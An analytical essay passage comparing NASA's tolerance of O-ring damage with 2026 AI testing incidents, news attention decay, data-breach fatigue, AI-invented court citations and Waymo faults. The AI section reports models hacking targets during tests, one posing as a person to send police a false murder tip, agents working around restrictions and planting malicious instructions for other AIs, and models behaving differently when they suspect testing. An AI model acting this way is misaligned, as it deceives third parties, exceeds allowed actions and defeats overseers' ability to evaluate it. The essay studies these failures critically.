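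Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Few of those transcripts can have come from a model with both a hacking task and an open connection. In AISI's test, where Mythos 5 had both, about one run in five went wrong. A company that measured the risk against all its transcripts would underestimate it for such models, repeating the mistake of the managers who looked at O-ring damage without the right comparison.

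Another incident from July stayed undetected for longer. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It posed as a person who might have information, Landymore reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

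Anthropic's August review looked for models that broke out of a test environment or took advantage of a badly configured one. It may have missed the tip because a model working on real web pages had no need to break out. The delay is better evidence of poor monitoring than of acceptance, because a company can't decide to tolerate an event it hasn't noticed.

### Stricter rules after July

NASA's managers never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings before Challenger, but the AI developers did stop some of their work. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. It also added a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment before the action takes effect. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building monitoring that can intervene during a test. It also took the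 more cautious view of near misses, warning that in several cases only human vigilance had kept a model from succeeding.

Anthropic's language became harsher as it learned more. In its first statement on the AISI incident, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about testing. In an October assessment, it described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". In its own follow-up that month, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

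On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic described the false tip and other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. NASA, by contrast, had usually responded to minor damage by raising the amount it would tolerate.

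OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it now trains these models without live internet access. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Withholding a finished product is stronger evidence that a company is acting on warning signs than a promise of better monitoring, because it delays revenue. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

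The pauses were short, and some work resumed before the investigations had finished. At the end of August, Anthropic was running its security tests again while its alignment assessment was still under way. NASA had likewise continued to launch in 2002 while it waited for the report on the foam, but Anthropic, unlike NASA, had added new safeguards first. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing or pausing some work but that "neither is stopping".

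Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered their companies' safety measures inadequate. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In October, Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In November, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

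People who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay, so their views may not be typical. This objection applies less to the reports about current employees, though those reports don't show how many people agree. Boisjoly's memos became public only after the accident, whereas the AI staff spoke out while their employers could still change course. Their warnings also show that the developers' stricter rules have not settled whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

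In these incidents, the models attacked others on their own initiative, mostly in tests with safeguards switched off, so none of them directly tests Rehberger's claim about products that act on untrusted text. AISI found that one agent had tried to plant malicious instructions for other AI systems to follow, so future prompt-injection attacks may not need a human to write them. But a developer could tighten its testing rules and still sell agents that act too readily on untrusted text.

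It is also too early to know whether the new rules will last. After Challenger, NASA began recording all anomalies and included engineers at every level of its launch reviews. Vaughan found that later political and budget decisions undermined some of the improvements, while NASA's safety offices were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. AI developers likewise pay for most of their own oversight and can revise their written safety thresholds. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate its incidents, but the initial agreement lasts only eight weeks.

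## How attention to a recurring event fades: news coverage and data breaches

Engineers who inspect a seal after every flight see the damage themselves, but most people learn of a recurring harm only when journalists report it. Researchers have repeatedly found that attention to a single event falls steeply in the days and weeks after it happens. Attention may also fall from one event to the next, so that the tenth gets less notice than the first. There is much less evidence for this second decline, even for data breaches, which have become a routine part of life online.

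### From alarm to boredom

The economist Anthony Downs named the *issue-attention cycle* in a 1972 essay on environmental politics, which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length. In this cycle, a bad condition exists for years while only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realize that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it threatens them, and others get bored. By then, another issue has usually caused alarm and taken over the news. The old one then gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

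In this account, people can lose interest in a problem without forgetting what the world used to be like. They may still think smog is bad but lose interest because they have seen how much it would take to get rid of it. Downs also thought that conditions were usually worse before the public became alarmed than afterwards, so public attention is a poor guide to the size of a problem.

The surge in news coverage of a single event can end in less than two weeks. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 articles from the weeks around six attacks and six disasters in the United States, including the Uvalde school shooting and the Maui wildfires. They calculated the share of articles about each event that appeared on each day, from a week before the event to 30 days after. On average, the share peaked on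 the fifth day, at about 9 percent for attacks and 8 percent for disasters. After ten days it was back to the level of ordinary news, about 3 percent. An even spread over the 38 days would put 2.6 percent on each day, so news outlets were still covering the events. Later articles about attacks focused more on legislation and court proceedings, and later articles about disasters focused more on federal aid.

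A proposed remedy can stay in the news longer than the event that prompted it. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, journalists wrote more about extreme risk protection orders, which let a court temporarily take guns from someone it considers dangerous. According to *News media coverage of extreme risk protection order policies*, this coverage declined slowly and stayed above its level before the shooting all year. Attention to gun violence, by contrast, often returns to normal within one or two weeks of a shooting. One likely reason for the difference is that states were passing laws to allow these orders, which gave journalists something new to report.

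### Does the tenth event get less coverage than the first?

Journalists look for news, so they are less likely to cover an event that resembles the last one. In a passage in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), the political scientist Danny Hayes writes that journalists move on to fresher stories unless new events keep drawing them back. A recurring harm supplies new events, but each is less novel than the one before.

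For *A topic among others*, Harjuniemi (2022) interviewed 18 Finnish journalists about how COVID-19 coverage faded. At first, newsrooms raced each other to publish the daily infection count. A tabloid journalist recalled that editors later sometimes forgot to assign it. By then, vaccines and a milder variant had made the count less important, and the journalists were also tired of the subject. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the war took over the headlines and newsrooms moved staff to cover it.

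Readers sometimes stayed interested after journalists had lost interest. When one reporter proposed a story on Finland's first cases of the omicron variant, an editor replied, "No one cares." The story was among the outlet's most read for five days. A managing editor at another outlet said the newsroom had stopped publishing daily counts partly because so many people were still reading them, which Harjuniemi interprets as an attempt to calm fear. These are recollections rather than counts of articles, but they suggest that a drop in coverage does not necessarily mean a drop in public interest.

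American commentators have described mass shootings as "white noise" that no longer moves anyone to act. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing internet searches, tweets, petition signatures and political donations just before and just after 44 public mass shootings between 2011 and 2021. The ten shootings with the most news coverage raised searches for "gun control" by an average of 2.18 standard deviations. The largest jump in tweets with #guncontrol, 3.81 standard deviations, followed the Atlanta and Boulder shootings of 2021, near the end of the period. The 20 shootings with the least coverage had no detectable effect on searches or tweets.

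After ten years of mass shootings, Americans were therefore still reacting to the ones that dominated the news. These results don't show whether a shooting of a given size is now less likely to make the news at all. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* reports that cumulative online coverage was greater at recent dates than at earlier ones, but a total can grow because there are more shootings or more websites. If coverage goes from ten events with 100 articles each to 40 events with 30 each, the total rises from 1,000 articles to 1,200 even though coverage per event falls by 70 percent. To detect such a decline, researchers would have to compare similar events over many years and allow for changes in the media. Such measurements seem to be scarce.

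### Measles in Bangladesh

News coverage can also become darker as a harm continues. In 2026, Bangladesh had its worst measles outbreak in two decades, with more than 97,000 suspected cases and 600 deaths. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) used an AI model to classify 403 headlines from seven English-language news outlets and checked a sample against human judgments. All but seven of the headlines were from 2026.

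| Month in 2026 | Headlines | Negative | Stressing the threat | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 32 | 56% | 44% | 9% |
| April | 160 | 65% | 56% | 22% |
| May | 172 | 80% | 69% | 11% |
| June onwards | 32 | 88% | 84% | 3% |

New suspected cases peaked at an average of 1,277 a day in the second week of May and fell to 981 by mid-June, but headlines kept getting more negative. Ahmed concludes that their tone followed the cumulative number of deaths, which was still rising. Someone who keeps a running total compares the present with the start of the outbreak, so each death makes the situation look worse. This happens even if people die at a steady rate, which someone with a moving baseline would come to see as normal.

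The rise in negative headlines between March and May is clear, but the evidence for what happened after the peak is weak. With only 32 headlines from June onwards, the increase from 80 to 88 percent is about three headlines and could be due to chance. Daily cases had also fallen by less than a quarter, so editors had little reason to write more positive headlines. A cumulative total can only go up, so any series that rises steadily will seem to follow it. The drop in the number of headlines is also uncertain, because the Internet Archive, which supplied the articles, had saved only part of June's coverage.

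Blame did not increase as headlines became more alarming. Only 37 headlines blamed anyone or anything, and 32 of those blamed failures of the health system, such as vaccine shortages, rather than named politicians. Ahmed counted any headline that gave a number of cases or deaths as stressing the threat, so some of the apparent alarm may just be newspapers updating the toll.

### Breach fatigue

A data breach exposes personal information, such as passwords or medical records, to people who should not have it. Researchers use the term *breach fatigue* for the apathy that may set in after people hear about too many breaches. Much of the evidence people cite for it covers only one breach or one point in time, so it cannot show that concern declines from one breach to the next.

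In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, disclosed a breach affecting 21.5 million people. Iowa State University's *Combating data breach fatigue* (2018) describes a study by Rui Chen and colleagues of more than 18,000 tweets with the hashtag #OPMHack from the following two months. Activity rose with each new development, such as the resignation of the agency's director, and then fell, by about 35 percent after the first news and 84 percent near the end. Chen interpreted the faster loss of interest as the acceptance or apathy that breach fatigue would produce. But all these tweets concern a single breach, and people may have found the later developments less important.

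A survey by the research organization RAND suggests that most consumers act after a breach, although Chen also said that most do nothing. Zorabedian (2019) reports in a blog post for IBM that 51 percent of respondents said they had changed a password or PIN, 24 percent said they had become more diligent, and 22 percent had done nothing. People may exaggerate how careful they are, and only 4 percent had started using a password manager, which would protect them better than one new password.

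People who do nothing after a breach may have reasons other than fatigue. Most participants in a study by Mayer, Zou and colleagues expected the breach to have no effect on them. Some intended to act but then forgot, considered the cost too high or felt that acting was no use. Breach notices may also contribute to inaction. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) examined 161 notices that companies had sent to consumers. The notices were long and hard to read, and many played down or obscured the risk.

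*The Silent Epidemic*, Phoebe Bryant's Temple University dissertation, includes a survey of 99 adults. Respondents who worried more about privacy were no more or less likely to show breach fatigue, and those with high security awareness were slightly more likely to ignore notices. Bryant concludes that people are unsure what to do rather than indifferent. The sample is small, but the conclusion fits the other findings. None of these studies compares how the same people respond to their first and tenth notices, so they cannot show whether repetition stops people from acting.

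Evidence about press coverage is just as patchy. The IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, relayed figures from the Open Security Foundation showing that the number of breaches reported in the world's media had fallen from about 1,000 a month between 2005 and 2008 to about 500. The foundation speculated that the press had become bored, but the drop could also mean that fewer breaches occurred or that fewer companies disclosed them. Later coverage seems to have grown. A researcher interviewed by the Hewlett Foundation described an increase in news about cyber issues in general, including during the 2016 election. *Data Breaches*, by Ullah, Wang and colleagues, counted breaches from news headlines and found that the number rose consistently over the years, which also suggests that journalists had not stopped reporting them.

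### Smaller falls in share prices

Investors have money at stake, and their reactions are easier to measure. Economists estimate how a share would have moved without the breach and subtract that from what it did:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return on a given day and *Rₘ* is the market's. The constants α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market, based on its returns before the breach. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1 percent, the share should fall by 1.2 percent. If the share actually falls by 3.2 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent. Adding up the abnormal returns over the days around the announcement gives the market's estimate of the damage.

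*The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* (Gatzlaff and McCullough) found a significant loss in shareholder wealth across 77 breaches from 2004 to 2006. *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures* (Charoen and Khern-am-nuai, 2024) found that stock market reactions to breaches at large American companies from 2013 to 2021 were significantly weaker than earlier studies had reported, and attributes this to a change in how consumers see breaches. But the studies cover different companies, and a breach that would hurt a small firm may barely matter to one in the S&P 500.

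In *The Impact Of Repeated Data Breach Events On Organisations' Market Value*, Schatz and Bashroush avoided this problem by comparing two breaches at each of 25 companies, all between 2005 and 2013. Over five days around the news, shares lost an average of 2.38 percent after the earlier breach and 0.16 percent after the later one. Much of this decline comes from the hotel company Wyndham, whose shares fell by 22 percent in February 2009, during the financial crisis, so the breach may not have been the main cause. Without Wyndham, the average loss after the earlier breach was 1.55 percent. The difference between the earlier and later breaches was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

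Even if the decline is real, investors may have learned from past breaches rather than grown numb to them. Schlackl and Pethig (2024) report in *Reactions to data breaches that pose (no) risk* that earlier research found breaches lower share prices and provoke angry posts but seem to have no lasting effect on consumers' behaviour or companies' results. Investors who have seen customers stay after earlier breaches have good reason not to sell after a new one. Schlackl and Pethig add that effects on consumers are hard to detect because researchers usually have no comparison group of people who never heard of the breach.

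### Laws that outlast attention

Laws on data breaches spread during the years in which breaches became routine, although Chen warned that lawmakers would have no motivation to act if people stopped caring about them. By March 2016, according to RAND, 47 American states and the District of Columbia required companies to tell people when they had lost their data. The last states followed in 2018. That year, the European Union also began to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to tell a regulator about any breach that puts people at risk, normally within 72 hours. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

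Some of the American laws followed particular breaches. California passed the first state notification law in 2002, months after hackers got into the payroll records of about 265,000 state employees. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians of a breach that also affected people elsewhere, because no other state required it to. After an outcry, many other states passed laws over the next two years. In 2018, Congress made credit freezes free, a year after the credit bureau Equifax disclosed the theft of data on about 147 million people. The timing makes a link plausible, although states also copy each other's laws. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012 to replace a 1995 directive, and negotiations took four years, so no single breach can explain it.

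Most states had passed their notification laws by 2010, when breach notices were still fairly new, so those laws are weak evidence that governments keep responding after the public has lost interest. The response to Equifax is better evidence because it came after more than a decade of notices. It also suggests that a large enough breach can still get lawmakers' attention.

Downs expected institutions to survive the loss of attention. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government had set up to fight poverty. It was still running programmes in 1972, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981.

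*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea more broadly by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Activity in most policy areas had a clear peak. In five areas, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. The comparison is rough, because the paper's first "decade" covers less than seven years and its last more than twelve. When the figures are recalculated per year, activity in welfare still roughly doubled after its peak in the 1960s, but activity in transportation fell. Abolishing an agency also counted as activity, so a high number does not mean the government was doing more about the problem.

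Some laws also depend on public attention. Americans who receive a breach notification letter have to change their passwords or freeze their credit files themselves, and each new notification law adds to the number of letters. If people stop reading them, companies can obey the law without making anyone safer. Charoen and Khern-am-nuai argue that the market has also become a poor deterrent because share prices react less to breaches, and that new regulation may be necessary. A regulator that can impose fines, as under the GDPR, can act on a breach that hardly anyone has noticed.

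## Two recurring AI failures: invented court citations and robotaxi faults

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The case, Mata v. Avianca, became notorious, and by November 2026 a public database listed more than 2,300 decisions about similar mistakes. A new case now attracts little notice and usually brings no fine, although courts have tightened their rules and imposed a few very large penalties. Driverless taxis also have recurring faults, but their operators know how many miles they drive, so researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. That comparison helps show when people are right to worry less about a failure that keeps happening.

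### From one case to more than 2,300

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, runs the database *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to the database, the lawyers for the plaintiff in *Mata v. Avianca* cited at least six decisions that did not exist to support their client's injury claim against the airline. When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel punished them for this as well as for the original error, and made them write to every judge named on a fake opinion.

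Charlotin started the list in April 2025, when he was teaching students about the limits of language models and could find little data. A month later it had 116 cases, and Willison wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that he had been naive to hope publicity about Mata would "inoculate a lot of lawyers". By late December it had about 712, some 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total passed 1,300 in April 2026, according to heise's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on 10 October. The latest figure, 2,334, comes from Robert's interview with Charlotin in the ABA Journal, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

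New cases may be getting rarer. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall is probably due to late additions. The four figures add up to 1,390, but the database has grown by about 1,620 since late December 2025, so roughly 230 of the additions must be older decisions. In May, Charlotin described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The first quarter has since reached 462, and the most recent quarters will probably rise too. In Canada there is no sign of a decline. Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*, reported 284 Canadian judgments in November and no slowdown in growth.

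Better models are also an uncertain explanation. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-4o made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, with errors in 6.57 percent of its citations. Newer models also put more citations in each document. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and many lawyers pay for better tools, so Charlotin may still be right about 2026.

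The errors may also have become harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. Anyone with a legal search engine can discover that a case doesn't exist, but finding an invented sentence attributed to a real case requires reading the case.

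### What the count includes and misses

The database contains decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. An entry therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the court punished anyone. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

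Charlotin's count omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares this count with the number of cases given warning labels by the legal search services Lexis and Westlaw. In early June, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, Lexis had labeled 889 and Westlaw 797. The totals for federal courts were fairly close, at about 720, 673 and 645. They differed much more for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw only 152. Differences of this size can't account for growth from a handful of cases to more than a thousand, but all three sources depend on published decisions, so they all miss fake citations that no judge wrote about.

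The total of 2,334 is also a poor measure of how often AI misleads a court. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and its comparison makes the problem look very small because most of those 40 million cases presumably involved no AI-written brief. The useful denominator would be the number of filings drafted with AI, which nobody knows.

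### Less news, stricter rules and few fines

The press has clearly lost interest in invented citations, as one would expect if people were coming to accept them. One would also expect judges to impose lighter penalties and courts to relax their rules, but neither has clearly happened.

Nobody seems to have counted news articles per case, but Charlotin's experience suggests that attention per case has fallen. For the first six months he gave four or five interviews a week, and he told Robert that things have since become easier, though interest remains high. He was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, so even a steady number of interviews would have meant about half as many per case. Unusual cases can still make headlines. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026), published in June, covers a dispute in which the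 lawyers on both sides had used AI.

Rules have become stricter in many places. More than 300 American judges now require some form of disclosure when lawyers use AI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026). In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule but declined to adopt it. That need not mean indifference, since lawyers already had a duty to check what they sign. A lawyer quoted by heise doubted that disclosure helps, because law firms' ordinary software now includes AI, so almost every document would need a label.

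Penalties are harder to interpret. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took these American figures from Charlotin's database:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 524 | 668 |
| Involving people representing themselves | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| With a monetary penalty | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral for professional discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |
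| With a penalty over $50,000 | 4 | 2 |

The share of decisions with a monetary penalty fell by more than half and the share with a disciplinary referral by almost three quarters, although Langham describes a continuing crackdown. The proportion of people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the drop. Unfinished cases may explain some of it, because a judge often identifies the invented citations first and sets the penalty months later.

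In an early copy of the database, 21 of the 50 decisions that Charlotin had listed from 9 to 23 January 2026 ended in a warning and only five in a fine or an order to pay costs. In four others, the judge had so far only demanded an explanation. Some judges threw out claims or struck documents from the record, and one ordered a lawyer's staff to read the transcript of the hearing about the error. Lawyers pay more often than these figures suggest, but Vaquill still found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, or 27 percent, and a professional sanction in 116, or 20 percent.

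Lenient outcomes may reflect minor offences. The database recorded only one or two errors in 31 of the 50 January decisions, and fewer than Mata's 18 in all 50. A judge who warns someone over a single bad citation is not necessarily more tolerant than Castel was.

Judges have come to expect fake citations and are less surprised by them, but they still condemn them. In July 2025, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, complained in a decision quoted by Bloomberg Government that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. An Indiana court called the work "an enormous waste of judicial resources" in a passage that Liu and colleagues quote.

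### Did judges lose patience, or were the cases worse?

The two penalties that attracted the most attention in 2026 both came in March. ComplexDiscovery reports a total of $109,700 in Oregon and $30,000 from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. It puts all American penalties for the first quarter at $145,000 or more, so these two made up about 96 percent of what it calls a wave. The tally is incomplete, since it gives $5,000 for all of January, while Charlotin lists a single Florida order for $7,000 that month.

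ComplexDiscovery attributes the Oregon total to one lawyer in one passage and to several Oregon cases in another. The one-lawyer version is probably right, because Vaquill found $110,204 in the database for a single case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over a winery. The lawyers in that case had filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. When they deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them, the judge called it a cover-up.

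The fine itself was only $15,500. An Oregon state court had set a price of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation, and the federal judge applied it:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

Most of the remaining $94,700 or so was apparently the other side's legal costs. The database lists ten invented cases and one false quotation in Mata. At Oregon's rates, the fine for those would be $6,000, compared with the $5,000 that Castel imposed in 2023. By that measure, fines for fake citations have barely changed. The Oregon lawyers paid more because they filed more fakes and because their opponents recovered their costs.

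The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen false or misleading citations and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees. The court explained that smaller fines had proved inadequate, which is direct evidence of lost patience. But these lawyers were unusually bad offenders. One had been publicly censured for lack of candour, and the other had been suspended for five years by a different court for lying to it. Both defied an order to explain themselves. The Sixth Circuit also did not say that AI had produced the citations, so the case may not belong in a tally of AI penalties.

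Bloomberg Government gives two further reasons for larger sums. Lawyers can no longer claim they didn't know AI makes things up, so judges are more willing to impose high fines. Opposing lawyers have also learned to ask for compensation for the time they spend exposing the fakes. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay the other side $59,500. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes an Alabama lawyer who owed more than $55,000 for the other side's fees. The judge in that case also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. These payments depend on how many hours the opponents bill, so they can rise even if judges' attitudes don't change.

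A record penalty is a poor guide to typical severity, because the largest of several hundred penalties will usually exceed the largest of a dozen even if judges behave as before. The median payment for American lawyers in the database is $3,000, less than the fine in Mata. In Delaware, a magistrate judge fined two lawyers $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Suspensions date back to at least November 2023, when Colorado suspended a lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern for the fakes. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026) announced a heavier sanction for a lawyer who had called her invented cases "citation errors".

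The highest penalties have risen mainly because the worst cases were very bad and opposing parties began claiming their legal fees. A smaller cause is judges' impatience, mostly with people who try to hide the error. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming.

### Why lawyers keep filing them

After three years of publicity, almost any lawyer could know that AI can invent court citations. Yet in April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited nonexistent cases, promised not to do it again, and then, as a justice noted, cited more at the end of the next sentence.

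Such repeat offenders are rare, however. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found only five lawyers who appeared in more than one. The failure recurs mainly because new people make it, not because the same people grow numb to it. Many of them had not understood that the tools could be wrong. About half of the 129 firms and public offices involved were solo practices, and another 40 percent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms are common in America, so these shares don't prove that their lawyers err more often, but Pfefferkorn thinks heavy workloads and a lack of support staff make AI especially tempting to them.

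Knowing about the risk in general doesn't ensure that people check a particular answer. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics. Some trusted it with numbers, and some ran short of time. In another experiment, at the Wharton School, people relied less on faulty AI answers when they received feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones, though neither measure eliminated that reliance.

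Checking citations can create false confidence. If 6.57 percent of citations are wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that all ten citations in a brief are right is 0.9343¹⁰, or about 51 percent. A lawyer who carefully checks one such brief will therefore find no errors about half the time, and may skip the check on the next. Similar reasoning followed each safe return of the space shuttle, though engineers could not test every seal in flight the way a lawyer can look up every citation before filing.

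People without a lawyer are less likely to hear the warnings and have fewer ways to act on them. Liu and colleagues note that American courts' guides for people representing themselves don't mention invented citations, and that many opinions are available only from expensive databases. Canada has a free national database where anyone can look up a case, but fake citations continue to increase there, which suggests that access alone isn't enough to prevent them.

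### Robotaxis and the rate of harm

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can calculate what is missing for court filings. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

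These are the company's own figures, and they depend on which human drivers it considers comparable. They are also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 270 million miles. With so few expected, a difference of one or two deaths could be chance.

If the figures are right, a person who follows the news could get the wrong impression of robotaxis, because reporters can cover the 18 crashes that happen but not the 82 that don't. The number of crashes also grows with the distance driven. If Waymo drove ten times as far at the same crash rate, it would have 180 crashes instead of 18, though each ride would be as safe as before.

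A robotaxi fleet with a good average safety record can still have a dangerous fault. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The company's cars had entered a work zone before, and a widely shared video showed another trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

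Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, although it said that nobody had been hurt and no car had crashed. Safety problems had already led it to halt freeway rides in California once that year. Its cars had been able to use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, Carscoops reported.

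The ban and the safety record are compatible, because a problem that occurs on few miles has little effect on an average over all of them. If 1 percent of Waymo's miles were in work zones, and its cars became ten times as dangerous there as elsewhere, the overall injury rate would rise by only 9 percent. A rate 82 percent below that of human drivers would then be about 80 percent below it. Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake one after another, as the three on the freeway did, whereas one human driver's error usually isn't repeated by others.

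California's regulator treated the incursions as warnings and, without waiting for an injury, restricted the cars only where the fault had appeared. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the order keeps the restriction in place until Waymo corrects the problems. NASA had a similar formal rule for its damaged seals, but its managers waived it before each launch.

### When getting used to a failure is reasonable

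The number of harmful events is the amount of use multiplied by the rate of harm per use:

harmful events = uses × harm per use

The number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. If use grows fivefold and the rate falls by half, there are two and a half times as many incidents, although each use is half as risky. Someone who then becomes less worried about taking a robotaxi has learned from the evidence. The count still matters to the people who have to deal with the incidents. A judge with three times as many fake citations to investigate has three times the work, even if lawyers are using AI more carefully than before.

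Waymo's figures justify less alarm about ordinary robotaxi crashes on city streets, but they are no reason to get used to cars driving into work zones. The absence of injuries there is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the cars may not have encountered a road worker yet.

The comparison also depends on what the technology replaces. People crashed cars long before robotaxis, so robotaxis that sometimes crash may still be replacing drivers with a worse record. Invented citations were extremely rare before generative AI, according to Liu and colleagues, so almost every one is an additional harm. AI may bring other benefits to courts, such as helping people who can't afford a lawyer, and Charlotin considers the fake citations acceptable in exchange for those benefits. But that argument doesn't depend on the error rate falling.

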